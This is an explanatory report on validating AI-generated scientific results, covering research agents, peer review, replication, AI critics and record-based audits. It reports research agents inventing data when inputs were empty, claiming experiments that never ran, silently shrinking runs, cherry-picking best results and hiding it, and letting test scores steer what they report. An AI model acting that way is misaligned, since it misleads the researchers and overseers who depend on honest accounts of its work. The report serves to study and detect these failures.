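# Validating AI-generated scientific results

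## What counts as validating a result that an AI system produced

AI systems now propose hypotheses, write and run code, analyse data, prove theorems and draft papers, and a few control laboratory equipment. An AI-generated result is a scientific claim for which an AI system did a substantial part of the analysis, experiment, proof or writing. Validating such a result means finding out whether other people can rely on it, and for what. Scientists have long validated one another's results through peer review and replication. Both still apply, but they developed around human authors, who worked slowly and could usually explain afterwards what they had done.

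Governments face the problem along with universities and companies. Three US federal laboratories have built fully automated, AI-driven materials laboratories, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, and the federal Genesis Mission aims to spread AI through government-funded science.

### From a question to a manuscript

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of a research project itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) excludes any set-up in which a person drives every step by prompting a language model. Agents that cover the whole path from idea to paper are often called AI scientists. One of the best documented is The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners.

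Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe how the system works in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Within a field the user names, a language model proposes ideas, each with a rationale and an experimental plan, and discards those too similar to papers it finds in a literature database. It then writes and runs code for the experiments. In the more open-ended version, these attempts form a tree. The system debugs failed attempts, a model picks the most promising ones to extend, and some branches repeat an experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) so that the system can report an average and a spread. After each experiment, the system writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a conference template section by section, and looks for works to cite. Finally, a component called the Automated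 Reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and merges them into a decision to accept or reject. A run takes from several hours to more than 15 and happens entirely on computers.

Although models have become much stronger since, a run from early 2025 is a useful example because the developers later reviewed the resulting paper and its code and published what they found, which few others have done. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that they gave the system the theme of a workshop on negative results in deep learning at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. The system produced about forty ideas. People picked three, ran each several times and chose the best manuscript for each, but did not edit the text, code or figures.

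One of these papers proposed a training penalty that discourages a network's internal representations from changing much between one piece of input and the next. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The paper reported that, in experiments on made-up arithmetic expressions, the penalty did not help and sometimes hindered training. Three workshop reviewers, who knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system but not which, gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. These scores were high enough for acceptance, but the developers withdrew the paper, as they had arranged beforehand. The other two papers did not score high enough to be accepted.

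The developers judged the paper more harshly in their own inspection. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set, so the network may have been tested on many examples it had already seen in training. The text could lead readers to think that the penalty acted on the network's hidden states (its running memory), but the code applied it to the input embeddings (the numbers that stand for each symbol). One caption gave a wrong interpretation of a curve, and one figure was inconsistent with the text. The paper also did not cite the 1997 article that introduced the LSTM, the type of network it studied.

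### Four separate questions

Whether the workshop reviewers validated this paper depends on what one wanted to know. Validating a result can mean checking one or more of whether the system did the work as reported, whether the claim is true, whether it is new, and whether it matters.

The paper did poorly on whether the system did the work as reported, and the reviewers did not catch the problem. One published review summarises the method as a penalty on changes in the hidden state, which is the misreading the developers feared. Undark describes worse cases, which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues found when they tested two research agents, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. Both seem at times to have made up a dataset, analysed it, and stated in the final report that they had used the original one. The AI Scientist-v2 also reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes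 100% on a task to which the researchers had added enough noise to make such scores unattainable.

An accurate report can still support a false claim. Even if the paper had described its penalty perfectly, its training and test data would still have overlapped, leaving every accuracy figure in doubt. Whether a claim is true also depends on how general it is. The workshop reviewers pointed out that experiments on a single kind of network do not justify a conclusion about neural networks in general.

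Novelty requires different evidence, because code and data can't show whether someone else has already published the idea. The AI Scientist searches the literature before it starts, but a paper that omits the founding article on its subject gives some reason to doubt how well such searches work. Of 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with any account of how the system checks that its ideas are new.

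Importance is the criterion that depends most on judgment. The developers thought this paper was a borderline acceptance for the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions, and not good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. A finding about short, artificial sums may be correct and original but still of little use to anyone.

### What peer review, reproduction and replication can settle

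In peer review, independent experts read a manuscript before a journal or conference publishes it. Verma (2026) explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this work, and that nearly all reviewers are unpaid. Reviewers are best placed to judge whether a result is new and important. They can assess whether it is true only as far as the manuscript allows, by asking whether the method suits the claim and whether the conclusions follow. They seldom learn whether the authors did the work as reported, because they mostly read the paper and not the code. The developers, not the reviewers, found the 57% overlap, and they had the code open when they did.

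Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data. A match shows that the reported numbers come from that code, which is strong evidence that the system did the work as reported. However, it is weak evidence that the result is true. Rerunning the workshop paper's code, for example, would produce the same accuracies with the same overlap.

Replication means doing the study again, with the same or new data, to see whether the result holds. It gives direct evidence of whether the result is true. A team that rebuilt the arithmetic task with separate training and test sets would soon learn whether the penalty fails as reported. Neither reproduction nor replication shows whether a result is new or important.

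A provenance record makes all of this easier. It includes the logs, code, data, random seeds and list of attempted runs that show how a system arrived at a result. The list of attempts is easy to overlook, but it matters because a good result picked from many tries is weaker evidence than the same result from a single try. The workshop paper, for example, was the best of several manuscripts on the same idea, which a reader of the paper alone could not know.

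Early automated science was good at recording how it reached its results. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) defines a robot scientist as a system that couples AI to laboratory robotics so that it can test hypotheses with real experiments. The best-known one, Adam, formed hypotheses about the functions of yeast genes and tested them with automated equipment. *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper on Adam, describes a record of more than 10,000 research units, nested ten levels deep, that links 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth to a logical description of the investigation. The team put this description online as plain text files in Datalog, a logic programming language, so a sceptic could trace a conclusion back to the hypothesis and measurements behind it. The record showed what Adam had done, but the team still repeated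 the key experiments by hand to check its conclusions before vouching for them.

Today's agents leave less of a public record than Adam did. Ding and colleagues found that developers released code for 83% of the 24 systems examined, but for only 38% did they release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Part of the difference from Adam is that it searched a narrow set of hypotheses that its makers could write in formal logic, whereas an agent built on a language model can pursue almost any idea that can be put into words. The AI Scientist does save scripts, error messages and metrics for each attempt, but it records what it learned in a prose journal, and nothing requires the final paper to match the journal.

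### More papers than reviewers can read

These gaps matter more because careful human readers have little time to spare. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the large AI conferences, received nearly 29,000 submissions to its main track. About 23,000 remained after compliance checks, nearly twice as many as reviewers had handled the year before, and AAAI had to almost triple its programme committee, to more than 28,000 people (AAAI, 2026). ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, an average of more than four reviews per reviewer.

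Submissions are also rising at arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took about eight years to double, then two years to double again. In October 2026 arXiv began limiting each researcher to two submissions a month, but it still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

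None of these counts separates AI-written papers from the ordinary growth of a popular field, and growth seems less dramatic in other disciplines. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) estimates that between a quarter and a half of economics working papers now contain AI writing, but it finds uneven growth and calls the submission figures from conferences and journals "a less dramatic story". Still, where an agent can finish a manuscript overnight and the reviewers are volunteers, the obvious step is to let AI do some of the reviewing. AAAI did this for its 2026 conference, adding one AI review to the human reviews of each paper that went to review.

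### Who checks the checker

An AI critic is an AI system that reads a paper or result and reports what is wrong with it. When it writes a peer review, people usually call it an AI reviewer. An AI critic's approval supports a result only if the critic would have objected to a bad one. That isn't safe to assume, because four of the six OpenAI models that Verma and colleagues tried as reviewers accepted nearly every paper. Relying on a critic's approval therefore requires evidence that the critic is reliable, and that evidence needs its own justification.

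The AI Scientist illustrates this difficulty in practice. Yamada and colleagues used their Automated Reviewer to argue that the system's papers improve as the underlying models improve. To justify using the Automated Reviewer, they compared its verdicts with past decisions at ICLR. To judge how much agreement to expect, they used a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of those papers. The validation therefore rests on human decisions that are inconsistent and that mix correctness with novelty and importance, so an automated reviewer could match them well and still be poor at spotting false claims.

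Adding more AI checkers does not obviously help. Developers can use an AI judge, which scores or ranks other outputs, to grade the reviews that AI critics write. They can also add meta-verification, a second check of whether the faults reported by a first checker really exist. Each addition may catch mistakes, but people also need a reason to trust it. The checkers may also tend to make mistakes on the same items, and where these correlated errors are common, agreement between checkers is weaker evidence than it seems.

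Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) audited 21 agent systems in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* and found that 15 relied only on internal validation, through self-review, models of the same family, or benchmark scores. The other six had some extra check, such as a second kind of model or a verification of citations, but none held back its results for an independent verdict. The audit covered systems built to run their own research loop and excluded those tied to a laboratory, so the proportion is weak evidence about AI-assisted science as a whole.

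A chain of checks has to end somewhere, and it can end in three ways. One is with a test whose result does not depend on opinion, such as whether a chemical forms in a flask or whether a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts the proof. The results of such tests still have to be interpreted carefully. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported dozens of newly made inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them.

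The chain can also stop at a measured error rate. Researchers can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in papers and count how many a critic finds. The critic's recall is the share of real errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. A critic with a recall of 60% misses four errors in ten. If the seeded errors resemble naturally occurring ones, users can use this figure to judge how much to trust a paper in which the critic finds no errors.

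A person or body, such as an editor, a programme committee or the head of an agency, can also take responsibility for the decision. This settles who must explain and correct a mistake, but it does not make the result any truer. It works badly when those people have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, because their signature then adds no further evidence to the AI critic's verdict.

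## Working out how the result could be wrong

Each check finds only certain kinds of error, so it makes sense to list the likely failures before choosing checks. The same six recur in studies of AI-generated results: invented or misreported numbers, experiments that never ran, weak comparisons, conclusions stronger than the data, misread literature, and claims of novelty for known ideas. Some fields have more detailed lists. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) compiled the CRED codebook, which classifies errors in public policy studies, and used it to test automated checkers.

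How often each failure occurs depends on the model, and published rates go out of date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Queen and Zou classed 44% as expired, meaning at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and 34% as weakened. Most expired findings were about capability failures, such as miscounting letters. Findings about models' preferences and judgment tended to last longer.

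### Numbers from the wrong place

The oldest failure rates in this section come from *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), which tested the first version of The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The system was asked to make recommender systems (software that suggests films or products) use less energy, and it worked from two supplied ideas and ten of its own. Seven of the twelve experiments ran and led to manuscripts, and four of those seven manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. The test covered one topic and one small dataset.

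Agents from 2026 write much more convincing papers, but the numbers in them are still often unreliable. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists from US Department of Energy laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these problems, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set for it. An AI judge compared each paper with its code and logs and failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records.

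The 84% failure rate depends partly on strict grading, since a single failed item on the integrity list failed the whole paper. It also depends on the judge. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a different model and set-up, and twice as many passed. Integrity failures are clearly common in these agents' papers, but the exact rate is uncertain.

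Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand to see what was wrong with the numbers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. For example, an accuracy score might be genuine but belong to a different model from the one named in the sentence.

An automated search of the agent's files for the reported value accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. A better check compares the number with the output of the run that the sentence describes. A number that can't be traced may still be correct. In a held-out sample, people could trace 57% of the claims that the team's automated checker had failed to certify.

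### Experiments that never ran

The other five experiments in the study by Beel and colleagues failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. Such failures are easy to notice because the system produces no manuscript. It is worse when an agent meets an obstacle and writes its report as if the experiment had gone as planned.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested for this directly. It gave seven models that were current in early 2026 a set of 33 research tasks that an agent could not honestly complete, three for each of 11 kinds of misconduct. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. Human annotators classed 15.6% of the 231 runs as outright misconduct. The total rises to 34.2% when it includes runs that had no misconduct but used a flawed method or left work incomplete. Because the tasks were designed to elicit misconduct, neither figure estimates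 how often agents fail in ordinary research.

None of the seven models tuned its method on the test data or reported only its favourable metrics in the tasks that invited those faults. But when the data were missing, all seven made some up, and they differed only in whether they said so. In one task, the data file contained nine column headings and no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature readings for four machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often. Better instructions may therefore make an agent more open about making up data without preventing it from doing so.

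Agents can also run a smaller experiment than the one they describe. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce scientific experiments and found shortcuts in 17. Sixteen attempts were incomplete, often because the agent ran out of memory or time. In six, the agent reduced settings such as the number of training passes without reporting the change. *PRBench* (2026) found that agents reproducing published physics papers sometimes output plausible results that they had never computed.

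An experiment can run and still test the wrong thing. Beel and colleagues gave the AI Scientist several ideas to test, including e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation splits a dataset into k parts and tests a model on each part in turn. The e-fold version is meant to save energy by choosing a smaller number of rounds, e, that still gives a reliable estimate. The AI Scientist planned to compare values of e from 2 to 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout, which a reader would notice only by checking the code against the plan.

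### Comparisons that favour the new method

The comparison in the same experiment was also faulty, because the AI Scientist did not rerun the ordinary k-fold method as a baseline. The e-fold method came out ahead, which Beel and colleagues point out is impossible, because e-fold shortens the k-fold procedure and can save energy but can't perform better. In another manuscript, the system presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as an improvement, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

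Newer models can bias a comparison in ways that are harder to detect. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a test in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a training method for language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong baseline to beat. The test compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

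Both models struggled and began to repeat nearly identical training runs and report the best scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Picking the best of several runs can produce a respectable gain by chance alone. If a method has no effect and its scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. A reader who sees only that score, next to an ordinary score for the baseline, will think the method works.

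Owen and Bye found that Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only changes within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. A fair comparison therefore needs the full list of runs, with both methods given the same number of attempts and the same time. Readers may not be able to tell from the finished paper that any of this is missing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Luo and colleagues found that data leakage and selection after the fact can stay largely hidden in a manuscript.

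### Conclusions stronger than the data

The clearest evidence that agents interpret data less reliably than they analyse it comes from a test of Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific. Kosmos analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours before writing its reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists to test each one through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos cited.

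The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The share was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 82.1% for statements about the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together. The last figure is rough because it corresponds to just 11 of 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about a third and four-fifths. The results also come from 2025 models, and the developer ran the study and chose the reports. Still, the order is what one would expect, since code can confirm an analysis but not its interpretation. At the overall rate, about five of the 25 claims in a typical Kosmos narrative would be wrong.

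One of Kosmos's successes shows how an interpretation can go too far. The system analysed data from the brains of mice in a protective, cooled state and found higher levels of certain building blocks of DNA and RNA. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making more from scratch. Its main finding closely matched that of the scientists who had collected the data. However, the dataset recorded only the amount of each substance at one moment, and ruling out new production would require measurements over time. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion is not definitive.

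*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Claude Opus 4.8, a mid-2026 model. The researchers gave it the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

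The lower-scoring paper was meant to design a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction model can handle. The agent tried several signals, mostly on data it had artificially altered, and all of them failed. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Before accepting a negative result like this one, a reader should ask how large an effect the experiment could have detected. If the test was so small that it would have missed a useful detector, its failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

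Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. A check of the records alone would therefore probably have passed both papers. Critical reading exposed their weaknesses, and AI reviewers could do part of that reading, since the agents raised many of the original authors' objections in their self-reviews and never recommended acceptance. However, the agents listed the most serious objections alongside many minor ones, and responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The evidence is limited to two questions, and the graders had already answered those questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. A further run on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of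 the same weaknesses, so they are less likely to be peculiar to one model.

Conclusions about causes need particular care. In one of the tasks by Yang and colleagues, a shop set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. High sales in one month therefore led to high advertising the next, whether or not advertising increased sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted the problem in a code comment but still ran a standard regression and reported a return on advertising of about 1,099%. Checking a result like this means asking what else could have produced the pattern, which here requires knowing how the shop set its budget.

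### Misread sources and old ideas

Invented references, once the best-known fault of AI writing, have become much rarer. In a 2023 study, 55% of the citations from ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented any. Checking that a reference exists takes little effort and is still worth doing, but it will now catch fewer errors. The more likely problem is a real source that does not support the sentence citing it, and a reviewer has to open the source to find that out. Experts could not support about one in six of the literature-based statements from Kosmos.

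Sometimes the text refers to the literature without naming a source a reader could look up. Yang and colleagues asked models to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a written procedure for making copper nanoparticles. Kimi 2.5 Pro filled the gaps with a specific centrifuge speed and solvent, and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step that never happened. Someone following the procedure would have had no reason to doubt either detail.

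An agent can also fail to cite the most important earlier work. The manuscripts that Beel and colleagues obtained from the 2024 model cited a median of five works each, and only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. The manuscript on e-fold cross-validation cited none of the existing papers on the method, even though they used the same name for it.

Omissions like this lead to false claims of novelty. The AI Scientist labelled all twelve ideas in that study as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small portions of data, and the two ideas Beel and colleagues had supplied, which they knew were not new. The system had searched a literature database by keyword and looked at up to ten results per query. Such a search easily misses ideas that other researchers describe in different words.

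More recent models may also use an idea without crediting its source. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol barely acknowledged earlier work in their write-ups, even where their reasoning showed that they had built on it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human researchers' paper, got the best score in the test by partly rebuilding the method from that paper. It did not mention the method, although it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Someone checking novelty should look at the agent's logs as well as the literature, because the logs may show where the idea came from.

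### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

A case from autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to settle whether a result is new. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence mechanism that biologists adapted for editing genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the discovery was new. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts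 and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026).

Each side could be right about much of this. If Anthropic's account is correct, information from the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the agents by the most direct routes. Two groups can find the same thing independently, so the Copenhagen team could have been first without anyone having copied it. A literature search would not have found the earlier work, because it was unpublished. Dated records from both groups could show who found the system first. Determining how much people guided the agents requires different evidence: the instructions people gave them and the steps that led them to these enzymes. The finding's importance was also uncertain, because in early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

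### Matching the check to the claim

Most papers contain several types of claim, so one check is rarely enough. In the table below, the entry for reported numbers is based on a direct count of the ways they go wrong. The other entries are judgments based on the cases above. The most likely failures may change as models improve.

| Type of claim | Likeliest failure | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
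| A reported number | The value is real but comes from another run, metric or experiment | Trace it to the run that the sentence describes |
| A statement that an experiment took place | The agent skipped it, cut it short or made up missing data | Open the input data, then compare the code and logs with the plan |
| A claim that a new method beats an old one | The best of many runs faces a weak or outdated baseline | Get the list of all runs, then rerun both methods with equal attempts and time |
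| An interpretation, cause or general rule | It goes further than the data allow | Ask an expert what else could explain the data, then test the claim on new data |
| A statement about earlier research | The source exists but does not support the statement | Read the cited passage |
| A claim of novelty | The idea is known under another name, or the model took it from earlier work | Ask a specialist to search under other terms, and look in the prompts and logs for the idea's origin |

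## Getting the records and running the checks that need no expert

Most of the checks in the table above need files that don't come with the paper, such as run logs and the list of attempts, so it makes sense to ask for them before anyone spends time reading the paper. Software can then do much of the first round of checking, and a careful person with no training in the field can confirm many of the faults it flags.

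### Faults that a finished paper hides

The strongest evidence for asking comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, the study behind the invented datasets and impossible accuracies that Undark described. They looked for four faults:

- choosing easy benchmarks (standard test datasets) that flatter the method
- data leakage, which lets test data influence training
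- reporting only the metrics that make the method look good
- trying many versions and reporting the one that did best on the test data

Human researchers have the same faults. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 648 papers from 30 fields affected by leakage.

Luo and colleagues tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, on an invented task that neither could have seen in training. The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. To test how the agents chose benchmarks, the researchers offered each one 20 datasets of graded difficulty under meaningless names and asked it to pick four. Difficulty did not affect the choices of Agent Laboratory, which took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist-v2 chose evenly across the difficulty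 levels at first. When the researchers also showed it the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its picks from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

To test for leakage, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that an agent that hadn't trained on the test data could hardly score above 80% or 70%. Neither agent trained on the test data. The scores above these limits came from runs in which The AI Scientist-v2 had shrunk or replaced the dataset, sometimes without saying so in the paper. To test how the agents chose metrics, they supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the labels so that one looked worse. Neither agent systematically favoured the better-looking measure, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one of the two whenever the instructions listed that one first, and The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither in 16 of 40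 runs.

The clearest fault was in how the agents selected results. Machine learning researchers should develop a method on training and validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each project, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. Before the change, The AI Scientist-v2 never chose that candidate in 200 trials; afterwards, it chose it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both agents were letting test scores influence what they reported, which inflates the published score, and a reader of the paper could not tell.

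The researchers then measured how much the records help an auditor. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of them with the fault, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge each one. It was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The share of faults it found rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of clean projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%. The gain was largest for leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

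These figures may overstate how much logs help. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the agents' own projects, so the researchers planted examples, and for leakage they edited the logs to match. Real logs may not record a fault so plainly. The auditing model dates from 2025, and a current one would probably do better, but even a much better model can't get evidence from a paper that leaves it out.

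### What to ask for

A reasonable minimum is:

- the code, including the program that calculated the scores, with the version of every software package it uses
- the data, or exact instructions for obtaining it, and how the agent divided it into training and test sets
- the random seeds
- complete logs of every run, including failed and abandoned ones
- the number of runs tried and the rule for choosing the one in the paper
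- the instructions people gave the agent, and a note of where they stepped in

Small omissions from the records can make results harder to reproduce later. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report*, which covers one submission to a conference for AI-written papers, found a full set of scripts for turning raw logs into charts. But the list of required packages gave no version numbers, so someone who installs them a year later may get different versions and perhaps different results.

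The list of runs and the selection rule matter most for the faults that Luo and colleagues found, and are also the easiest items to reconstruct wrongly afterwards, so it is better to write the rule down before the runs begin. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, makes a similar argument about human-led research that uses AI. Journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, and Trattner proposes keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

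Reviewers usually have to ask for the records, because many are not public. Developers released code for 83% of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, but seeds or execution traces for only 38%. Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works, kept 35 and coded the full text of 26 (the 24 systems and two other works). They recorded missing disclosures as missing instead of guessing. A second coder agreed with them less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the rate for novelty checks, also 38%, is less reliable than the others. The rates cover only what developers have published. Some systems may save unreleased logs, which reviewers may be able to get by asking.

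Well-prepared files save work later. *ReproBridge* (2026) tested 409 reproduction tasks from eight machine learning papers, attempting each once with the original code and once with a version prepared for reuse. People judged 33 outcomes invalid with the original code and six with the prepared version. Tasks from one paper often share the same files, so this is closer to a comparison of eight papers than of 409 independent cases.

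### An audit of 75 papers

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) applied such checks to the work of five research agents. Each agent wrote 15 papers on five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of sending data across cloud networks, and all five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the results of four checks.

| Research agent | Rerun confirmed the reported score | Code broke the task's rules | References that do not exist | Paper describes what the code does |
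|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Meng and colleagues work at Google and built ScientistOne to meet the standard that the audit measures, so its high marks are less informative than the reasons the other agents failed. The team also had to adapt the other four agents to the problems. The AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit, and they advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or on the match between paper and code.

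### Do the references exist, and do they support the text?

Software can check that a reference exists by looking it up in scholarly databases. In one audit, software searched four databases by identifier and title, a language model compared near matches, and people confirmed every flagged entry. The check takes little effort and is still necessary, because at least one government report has cited studies that do not exist.

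The share of invented references depended mainly on where the systems got them. ScientistOne and The AI Scientist-v2 retrieve theirs from databases, and none of their 496 entries was invented. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory, and 21% and 9% of their entries, respectively, matched no real publication. Newer models invent fewer references, but looking them up is still safer. AutoResearchClaw had three bad entries, one in each of three papers, all because a file supplied with the software listed a real 2013 paper under the wrong title.

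Finding out whether a source supports the sentence that cites it takes more work, because someone or something has to read the passage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a test system for this, which it describes in NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*. A user supplies a research question and a fixed set of trusted documents that people have chosen. The system examines every passage for relevance, writes a report with citations, and runs three automated checks, called probes, on each citation:

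- Faithfulness: does the source support the claim?
- Completeness: does the text give the source's full message, or only the convenient part?
- Sufficiency: is the evidence in the source strong enough for the claim?

In each probe, a language model applies a written rubric and returns a verdict with its reasons. The system stores these verdicts with the report, so a reader can see which passage supposedly supports each sentence. According to the slides for NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), the completeness probe should flag a report that changes a source's "suggests" to "proves". The sufficiency probe should flag a report that presents a local finding as a general one.

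Using a fixed set of documents removes the literature search as a source of error and defines in advance what counts as a correct answer. But a sentence can pass all three probes when the document behind it is wrong or out of date, and the probes can't detect that an important study is missing from the set. NIST calls the system a demonstrator and plans to measure whether it makes reports more accurate. Until then, the verdicts are more useful for finding passages to read than for proving that a report is sound.

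### Do the numbers match the logs?

A number is easiest to check if the agent records its origin while writing. In ScientistOne, each sentence containing a result carries a hidden tag that points to a line in the experiment log. A program then compares the number in the sentence with the one on that line. Meng and colleagues checked 639 numbers this way across ScientistOne's 15 papers, and 627 matched. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the program mistaking the "80" in "80GB GPU" for a result. The researchers found between two and four real mismatches by hand.

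Two details weaken this result. The program accepts any difference of up to 5%, so it would pass a reported accuracy of 90% when the logged value is 86%, and many published improvements are smaller than that. The agent also chooses the line that the tag points to, so a matching number could still come from the wrong experiment. Most of the unsupported numbers in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled arose this way. The tag should identify the run, the metric and the dataset as well as the line, and the checker should compare all of them with the sentence.

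The AI Scientist-v2 made this mistake in the audit. In one paper, the code it submitted scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. The higher score was real, but it came from a side experiment in which the agent had removed one component of the method. The part of the system that wrote the paper had access to the results of every stage. The same mistake explained four of the agent's seven failed score checks, although in one of them the paper reported a worse score than the submitted code produced.

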